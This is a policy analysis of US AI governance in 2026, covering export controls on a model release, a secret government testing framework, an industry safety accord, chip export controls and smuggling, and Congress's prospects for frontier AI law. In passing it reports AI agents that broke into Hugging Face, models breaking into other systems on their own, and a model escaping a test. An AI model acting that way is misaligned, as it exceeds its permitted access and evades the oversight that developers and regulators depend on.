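An export control is also a poor tool against many of these dangers because it only limits access by foreigners. It would not stop an American from misusing a model, or a company from running an unsafe system internally with American staff. The Fable 5 letter led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Once companies have such controls, a similar letter would leave a dangerous model available to Americans.

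The episode also affected OpenAI, which the government asked to begin its late-June launch of GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI complied but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the June order's voluntary process. This threat gives developers a reason to cooperate. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and still lost access to its market three days after it, so other companies might doubt that cooperation offers much protection.

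The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic's position is similar. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

### A testing framework that outsiders can't read

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework by the order's deadline of August 1 and briefed selected companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it would show the details only to participating companies. Some details leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials from several parts of the administration would take part in reviews, and the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. These security measures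 are important because government access gives spies another way to steal a model.

It is unclear whether the framework changed what companies did. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its powerful Astra model for review and called the process "productive". But OpenAI had agreed to government testing two years earlier, so it might have submitted the model without the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part.

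Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because a published test could show attackers which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Those reasons don't apply to basic facts such as how many models the government has reviewed and whether any company changed a release as a result. Without such facts, nobody outside the review process can tell whether it reduces risk.

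### The accord, the Force and the FTC

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved and make sure problems get fixed.

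The accord is much broader than the June order. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and models that break into other systems on their own, and it applies during training as well as before release. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, has not signed it.

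Banks and listed companies control their finances in a similar way, with an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee. But a listed company must publish its accounts under common standards, and regulators can punish both the company and its auditor if those accounts are false. The accord has no equivalent of these requirements, which are a large part of why investors trust financial audits.

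Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial reporting, so he should know what makes an audit credible. The Force's senior members can easily get the president's attention, but Trump or his successor could easily disband it.

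The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has legal powers that the accord lacks. It can demand documents and sue companies for deceiving customers, perhaps including a company that claims safeguards it doesn't have. Consumer protection law is less suited to deciding whether an honestly described model is too dangerous to release. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories.

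### First step or self-policing?

On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, and set dates for parts of the accord. CNA (2026) reports the dates from a White House statement. The companies could meet them in ways that achieve very different amounts:

| Commitment | Date | Minimal version | Version that could reduce risk |
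|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Existing safety staff get a new title | The team can delay training or a release |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | The auditor reads documents the company selects | The auditor can examine models, logs and internal use |
| Announce a process for internal controls | December 31, 2026 | A statement of principles | Specific tests and rules for containing models |
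| Have minimum standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | Each company writes its own and keeps them private | The companies publish common, measurable standards |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | January 31, 2027 | The committee hears a presentation | The committee orders changes and checks them |

The last commitment is the weakest, since the companies only "will aim" for their committees to meet by that date.

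People who see the accord as a first step can point to several useful effects. A law like the FRONTIER Act would need outside auditors who understand frontier AI, and there are few of them. Six rich customers could pay for auditors to learn the work before any law requires it, which would make a law quicker to carry out. Written warnings to a board are hard to ignore, because a court or a whistleblower may later reveal them. And a company that already pays for audits may prefer a law that makes its competitors pay too, which could make such a law easier to pass.

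Sceptics reply that each company chooses its own auditor, decides what to publish and faces no penalty for doing nothing. A report summarised by IANS argues that Washington will depend on companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems independently. Much of the structure also existed before the accord. OpenAI's board, for example, set up a safety committee in 2024, yet two years later the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

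On present evidence, the sceptics are right that nothing forces a company to act on a bad audit. The accord may still influence companies, because the December 3 dates give journalists, employees and members of Congress something definite to check. It might at least push companies such as Meta and xAI towards practices that OpenAI and Anthropic have had for longer.

Most of what happens by January 31 will not settle the question, because companies would probably hire auditors on either account. In invented numbers, suppose there is a 95% chance that all six do so on time if the accord is a real first step, and an 80% chance if it is mostly for show. If they all do it, the odds in favour of the hopeful reading should rise by a factor of only

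0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2.

A company publicly delaying or restricting a model because of an auditor's finding would be much better evidence. Suppose the chance of seeing this by the end of March 2027 is 10% if the hopeful reading is right and 1% if the sceptical one is. Then a single case would multiply the odds of the hopeful reading by ten. If there were no case, the odds would fall only from 1 to about 0.91, since three months is a short time and a company might fix a problem without announcing it.

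An auditor could also provide evidence by publishing its terms of access, criticising a client by name or resigning over a refusal to fix something. If the six companies adopted the same minimum standards, outsiders could compare them. If another model escaped a test, it would matter whether the auditor had warned about the weakness and how the board had responded. The White House could provide evidence sooner through its response to any company that has no auditor on January 1. Officials can name the company, move the deadline or say nothing.

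## What do the chip export controls show?

Export controls on AI chips have been in force since October 2022, longer than any other binding federal measure aimed at advanced AI. The reporting duty that President Biden imposed lasted under fifteen months. The chip controls survived the change of president, although both administrations kept rewriting them, so they are the best evidence of what agency rules can do. But they govern who may buy chips, not how anyone builds or tests AI, so they could work as intended and still do little about catastrophic risk.

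### From the A100 to the H200

The first rule, dated October 7, 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that reached both of two limits. One was 4,800 for processing power, which the Commerce Department now measures as total processing performance (TPP), or trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works with. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, scores about 5,000. The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

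The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before Commerce revised the rule in October 2023. The revision dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence, and set lower limits for chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the basis of the system that made it famous in early 2025.

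Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the processing power of the newer H200 but enough memory bandwidth to be very good at running trained models. Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million H20s. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then allowed them again in July. Beijing responded by restricting imports of the chip.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and approved data centres, and controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. That announcement was enough to end the rule's practical effect, though it stayed on the books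 for eighteen months in total. It was formally repealed only last month, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Commerce Department carried this out by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce supply to American customers or exceed half the number of chips sold to them, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff on those that passed through the United States.

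The H200 dates from 2024 but was far from obsolete. The Institute for Progress found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

### Approved chips that Beijing kept out

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records for these sales on November 19, 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce had approved 879,868. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000) and Baidu (43,000), all on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to China's military. According to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*,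 the ride-hailing company DiDi had approval for almost 100,000.

An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. If all the chips had arrived, they would have provided nearly twice as much processing power as all the foreign AI chips China had legally bought until then. But none had shipped by May 11. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that very few had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

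The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August it began to let in limited numbers of H200s under its own import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. The two figures can't describe the same chips, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China but gave no reason.

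Washington had relaxed the controls a great deal by early 2026, but chip deliveries to China were still low, in large part because of China's own industrial policy. Deliveries alone would therefore make American policy look stricter than it was.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. Nvidia's records and a Bloomberg investigation suggest that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though nobody has proved this. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

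Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June its agents inspected a Megaspeed site with the Singaporean authorities. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. But Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology, until November 23, 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

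On October 29, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her on November 8 and resigned on November 12. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Officials disagree about the evidence that she worked for Chinese intelligence, and the attorney general has said investigators have reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang says he never believed she was a spy. According to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, he accepted in closed testimony on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

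The Entity List notice covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Commerce will normally refuse licences to sell to any of them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that in the notice Commerce cites a significant risk of diversion but does not claim that any occurred. With a standard of proof this low, Commerce didn't need to finish a criminal case before acting, which makes the delay harder to excuse. Commerce may have waited to avoid alerting suspects, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the June 2025 inspection.

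### Rented chips

The controls of 2022 and 2023 mainly restricted where chips went. A Chinese company could still legally rent the same chips in Malaysia, subject to some limits on how it used them. The interim rule of November 16, 2026 now restricts such rentals above 12 million TPP.

The rule makes suppliers find out who a data centre's customers are. If the operator can't or won't identify them, Commerce presumes the supplier knew about any Chinese customers. Companies can't avoid the limit by splitting capacity between linked sites. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for many American companies and some approved organisations.

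Commerce also announced that an older rule had always covered chips bought on behalf of Chinese companies, including chips in foreign data centres used mainly by those companies. It told firms that had read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. An agency can extend its reach quickly through how it interprets existing rules, but companies then have less reason to trust the wording of those rules, and a court may reject the interpretation.

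### How much computing power has China lost?

ChinaTalk counted China's AI computing power by source in the first half of 2026, before the H200 deliveries, and expressed each source in H100 equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
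| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases comes mostly from company accounts and is fairly reliable. The rental figure is the least certain, since it combines known data centres with a guess about undiscovered ones. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the computing power Chinese AI companies would need for their models and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't compare results until they had finished, though the second admits that both could be wrong by similar amounts. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million, cited earlier, is more recent.

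About half of the total came through smuggling or foreign rental, so the controls have leaked badly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the smuggled volume in two ways. The first added up alleged cases, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all smuggling (plausible range 10% to 80%). The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each. The central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000, and a weighted combination gave the 660,000 cited earlier.

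About nine-tenths of the alleged volume comes from two cases. One involves Megaspeed, and the other involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Trade statistics provide some independent support for the allegations. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

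There seems to be no published estimate of how much computing power China would have had without any controls, but the H20 figures allow a rough calculation. China's 1.5 million H20s have the processing power of about 224,000 H100s. If Chinese companies had bought the same number of H100s instead, they would have gained the equivalent of 1.27 million more H100s, raising the 2.8 million total by 45%. If they had spent the same amount, almost $18 billion, on H100s at an assumed $30,000 each, they would have gained about 380,000, or 14%.

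Neither figure accounts for the smuggling and renting that legal sales would have replaced. Both also exclude Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and the loss from being unable to buy those chips could be larger. The Institute for Progress estimated that even the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip, would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and would let Chinese laboratories match American supercomputers at a similar cost.

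China's own factories have not filled the gap. Epoch AI notes that Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while China legally received about a million Nvidia processors. David Feith of the Hudson Institute expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide only 1% to 2% as much computing power as American production, based on figures from the Institute for Progress.

Chinese developers have said little in public about what limits them. In the best-known statement, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that many others would buy more American hardware if both governments let them.

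### Does this lower catastrophic risk?

The controls have probably kept China from getting a good deal of computing power. Whether this makes a catastrophe less likely depends on what people do with the resulting lead.

Amodei argues that a lead over China gives American developers time to be careful, but the controls don't make them use it that way. OpenAI's closest competitors are also American, so weakening Alibaba gives it no extra time if it fears that Google or Anthropic will launch first. The lead is more useful to a government that wants to slow all American developers at once, because it reduces the risk that China overtakes them. The controls are therefore much more useful when combined with domestic safety rules.

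Control of chips could also help governments enforce an international agreement. To enforce a limit on large training runs, inspectors would need to know who has large numbers of advanced chips, which are easier to count than algorithms. Washington could offer chips in exchange for inspections. So far this leverage is mostly theoretical. When Trump allowed H200 sales, the published conditions protected American supply and brought in revenue but included nothing about AI safety. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which suggests that it would not give up much to get them. Smuggling also makes verification harder, because inspectors would most need to find the chips that owners have hidden.

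Nvidia and others object that export controls make China self-sufficient by giving Huawei a protected home market. The controls may well have started that process in 2022. However, Beijing restricted imports of H20 and H200 chips after Washington had allowed their sale, so it now seems to want independence whatever the United States does. Huawei already has plenty of customers. Shortages of memory and manufacturing equipment limit its output, and selling China more Nvidia chips would do little to change that. The controls' effect on rivalry between the two countries is harder to judge. Their governments have kept talking about AI, but a China that no longer needed Taiwanese chips would have less to lose from a war over Taiwan.

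For people who worry mainly about loss of control, a bigger problem is that the controls impose no safety requirements on American developers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company with excellent access to chips. The controls may also speed up the most advanced work, since American laboratories may get the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China, especially when supplies are short.

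On balance, the controls probably lower the risk of misuse by the Chinese state and of an accident in a Chinese laboratory over the next few years. They do almost nothing to prevent accidents in American laboratories and might make them slightly more likely. So their R in the leverage formula is probably positive, but much smaller than you might expect from their effect on China's computing power.

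### What this implies for other agency rules

An agency can act quickly once it has legal authority. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after Commerce announced it. Noticing and fixing loopholes took much longer. Commerce needed a year to deal with the A800 and H800, another eighteen months to stop the H20, and four years to restrict foreign rental on a large scale. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed making cloud companies check their customers' identities, but it never finished the rule. AI safety rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation would probably also have loopholes that take a long time to close, since developers can design models to stay just below the threshold.

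Enforcement has been weaker than the rules. *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* (Business Today) reports that prosecutors under Trump have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, but Epoch AI's central assumption is still that most smuggling goes undetected. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. If officials can lose track of tens of thousands of physical chips with serial numbers, they may find it even harder to check how a company tests software inside its own data centres. The November rule's presumption of knowledge is therefore worth copying, since it prevents a company that fails to collect information from using its ignorance as a defence.

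Nvidia's influence is hard to separate from the government's own judgement. Jensen Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Even if it did, the order of events is discouraging. Journalists had documented large-scale smuggling in 2024, and Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Commerce announced the rental rule 18 days after the Times reported on Alice Huang, and the Entity List additions a week later. Officials must have started some of this work earlier, but the scandal seems to have prompted action that two years of evidence about smuggling had not.

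The controls also show that T, the chance that a policy arrives in time and lasts, can differ greatly between parts of the same policy. The basic restriction has lasted four years because both parties distrust China. The details have been much less stable. The Diffusion Rule was effectively abandoned within four months, and one administration stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again three months later. A safety rule for American developers would have no foreign rival to unite the parties behind it, so it might be as unstable as those details.

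### The defence bill

Congress is trying to make some of the controls harder to reverse. As of December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill but had not released the final text. Eastland reports that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the three bills.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and some other countries for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres.
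- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies directly. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned this.

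Reports differ on how long the chip ban would last. Lau and colleagues described a revised version on December 1 as permanent, while Eastland's later report gives the 18-month minimum. Either version would be a smaller change than it sounds, because Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China. The H200 is a generation older, so a ban on Blackwell-level chips would seem to leave the case-by-case licences in place.

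The Overwatch Act as introduced would also have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then have blocked a licence by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. It is unclear whether these provisions survive in the final text. If they do, the president could still veto a resolution blocking a sale he wanted.

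The tracking requirement may be the most useful part for reducing catastrophic risk, because an agreement on large training runs would also depend on knowing where chips are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said tracking was untested and might be impossible. On November 30, Nvidia announced it would require many of its foreign cloud customers to use software that can report the location of their processors.

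Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants more military spending and continued funding for the Iran war. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group supports AI safeguards, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Tim Scott has since consented to the bills, so the chance is probably higher now.

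## Can Congress pass a binding law?

The three chip bills that may soon become law would impose no safety duties on American developers. Sceptics doubt that Congress can pass a law that imposes such duties, so they think work on one has almost no chance of success. Congress's record strongly supports this objection.

### How many bills become law

In 2021 and 2022, members of Congress introduced 15,234 bills and joint resolutions, and 362 (2.4%) became public laws, according to Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). The share was 8.4% in 1947 and 1948. It has fallen further since 2022, according to counts in LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. LegiScan's shares are slightly lower than Brookings' because LegiScan apparently also counts simple resolutions, which can't become law.

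| Congress | Measures introduced | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–22) | 17,823 | 365 | 2.0% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
| 119th (to mid-June 2026) | 16,767 | 101 | 0.6% |

The 118th Congress enacted fewer laws than any other since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). The present Congress may enact even fewer, since TribLive calculated in March that it was on pace for about 130. Legis1 is more hopeful because earlier Congresses since 2003 nearly doubled their totals after this stage, and the present one would reach about 200 if it did the same. Even 200 would be less than 1% of the 23,000 measures that TribLive's projection implies.

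These percentages understate Congress's ability to pass laws. Members introduce many bills only to show where they stand, and the same proposal often appears in both chambers, so at most one version can become law. Congress also puts more of its work into a few very long laws than it used to, so a proposal can become law as part of another bill while its own bill counts as a failure. By Brookings' count, the average public law grew from 2.5 pages in 1947–48 to 24 in 2021–22. The number of laws fell by 60%, but their total length nearly quadrupled.

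AI bills seem to pass no more often than other bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts 107 AI bills in Congress in 2024. State legislatures enacted 99 of the 635 AI bills introduced that year, and 145 of 1,208 in 2025. As of August 3, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed one enacted AI law from the present Congress.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Its Senate sponsors were Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the first lady campaigned for it. Nobody wanted to defend the conduct it punished, and its main burdens fell on the people who publish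 such images and on social media companies. Cruz and Klobuchar later worked together on the Senate's draft frontier AI bill, which has much more powerful opponents.

Other AI measures have passed inside larger bills. The defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025 included the COINS Act, which covers American investment in AI and other sensitive technologies in China and several other countries. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) explains that the COINS Act wrote an updated version of existing Treasury rules into statute. This precedent is encouraging for people who hope Congress will make executive action more durable. The defence act also covered how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

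Congress can also legislate on AI through spending bills. A package in January 2026 included up to $10 million for CAISI and at least $55 million for other federal work on measuring AI, as Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports. The next package passed the House 217 to 214. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) lists its instructions on AI, including one for a Treasury report on using AI against money laundering. Many of these instructions are in the statement accompanying the law, not in the law itself.

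None of these measures imposed a safety duty on a frontier developer. All but the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed as part of bills that Congress needed to enact anyway, and most concerned foreign rivals or the government's own use of AI.

Opponents can stop a frontier safety bill at any of several stages, some of them long before a final vote. Most bills never get a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Obernolte's whistleblower bill has been waiting for one since May 2025. The American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 earlier proposals, has been waiting since April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. A bill may also pass one chamber and stall. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which covers Chinese use of rented chips, but it isn't yet law. Even a measure that gets into a must-pass bill can be dropped in the last round of negotiations,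 as the GAIN AI Act was in 2025. That act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips. Eastland reports that its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

### The votes from January 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats (including independents who sit with them) to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The Senate count is complete because the Associated Press called the last race, in Alaska, for Mary Peltola on November 17 (NPR, *These are the races in the House that haven't been called yet*, 2026).

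Three House seats were still undecided at the start of December. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) reports that a Democrat leads by 324 votes in a Minnesota district, where officials expect to certify a recount on December 8. Two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on December 12. The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats vote together.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
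|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31, about one in six |

Four Republican senators are not many. Crowell & Moring reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to take up a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs that data centres cause. Republicans hold 53 seats until January, so at least 26 of them must have voted yes. But the bill offers something to builders as well as consumers, and the Senate still has to amend it and vote on final passage.

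It is harder to find four Republicans who support the same frontier AI bill. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill that would create a right to sue when AI agents hack somebody. Banks has worked mainly on chips. John Thune and Cruz took part in the negotiations over the Senate draft, but many Democrats oppose overriding state AI laws, as that draft would. A bill would also need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who defects.

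The filibuster hardly matters for a bill that Trump opposes. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule in January and pass a strict AI law with 56 votes, but he could veto it, and they would then need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override him. If he accepted a bill, the four Republican votes needed to reach 60 would probably follow. He wouldn't have to endorse it, since a bill that the president neither signs nor vetoes normally becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is in session.

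Congress overrode 6 of the 36 vetoes it received between 2001 and 2022, according to Brookings. The only override of Trump's first term came on January 1, 2021, after he vetoed the annual defence bill. Large majorities of both parties had supported that bill before the veto, and no frontier AI bill has drawn similar support.

A rough formula shows where more effort would help most. If p is the chance that Trump accepts a bill, a is the chance that it passes if he does, and b is the chance that it passes over his opposition, then the chance of a law is

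p × a + (1 − p) × b.

With invented values of 40% for p, 50% for a and 3% for b, the result is about 22%. Raising p by ten percentage points would increase it to about 27%, while doubling b to 6% would increase it only to about 24%. An advocate who wants a law before January 2029 should therefore care more about what Trump and a few Republican senators would tolerate than about making a Democratic bill more ambitious.

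Trump's worry about losing ground to China is a strong argument against a power to block releases, but a much weaker one against a duty to report accidents. He also signed the September accord, which leaves room for a later law. In March, his administration published a legislative framework whose aims included protecting children, controlling electricity costs and preventing censorship. In the Associated Press article of December 4, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats could look for ways to align their proposals with this framework, though he thinks they may struggle to do that while convincing voters that all their concerns have been addressed.

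### What $117 million bought

Two networks of political committees together spent at least $117 million on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter ones, spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

The AI industry funds both sides. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On the other side, Public First Action had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026)). Both groups raised large sums for single-issue groups, though the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent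 more than $445 million.

When NDTV Profit's article appeared, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed had been elected to Congress, and two races were still undecided. Public First won 10 of 17. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it, so these win rates are weak evidence of the money's effect. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

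The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI law, and he lost. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so his defeat does not prove that the industry can punish a regulator. It may still have frightened other politicians, which election results would not show. It also mobilised AI safety advocates. Many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's role, and he backed out of a planned donation of another $25 million.

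Elsewhere the industry's money achieved less than its donors must have hoped. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a committee closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First's successful candidates included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado and will now sit in the House.

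Politicians backed by the AI industry don't always oppose regulation. The AI super PAC Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his June primary, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported beforehand. In July he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary shut down a dangerous model. The super PAC objects mainly to differing state rules, some of which the bill as introduced would have replaced.

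Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. He is probably right about recorded votes on bills the public has heard of. Voters are much less likely to notice when a committee chairman declines to schedule a markup or a negotiator deletes a clause, which is where lobbyists are most useful. For example, Nvidia got one chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed in 2025, when few people were paying attention. Similar measures survived the same stage a year later, when the company's chief executive was testifying on national television.

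### Public opinion, and how much it matters

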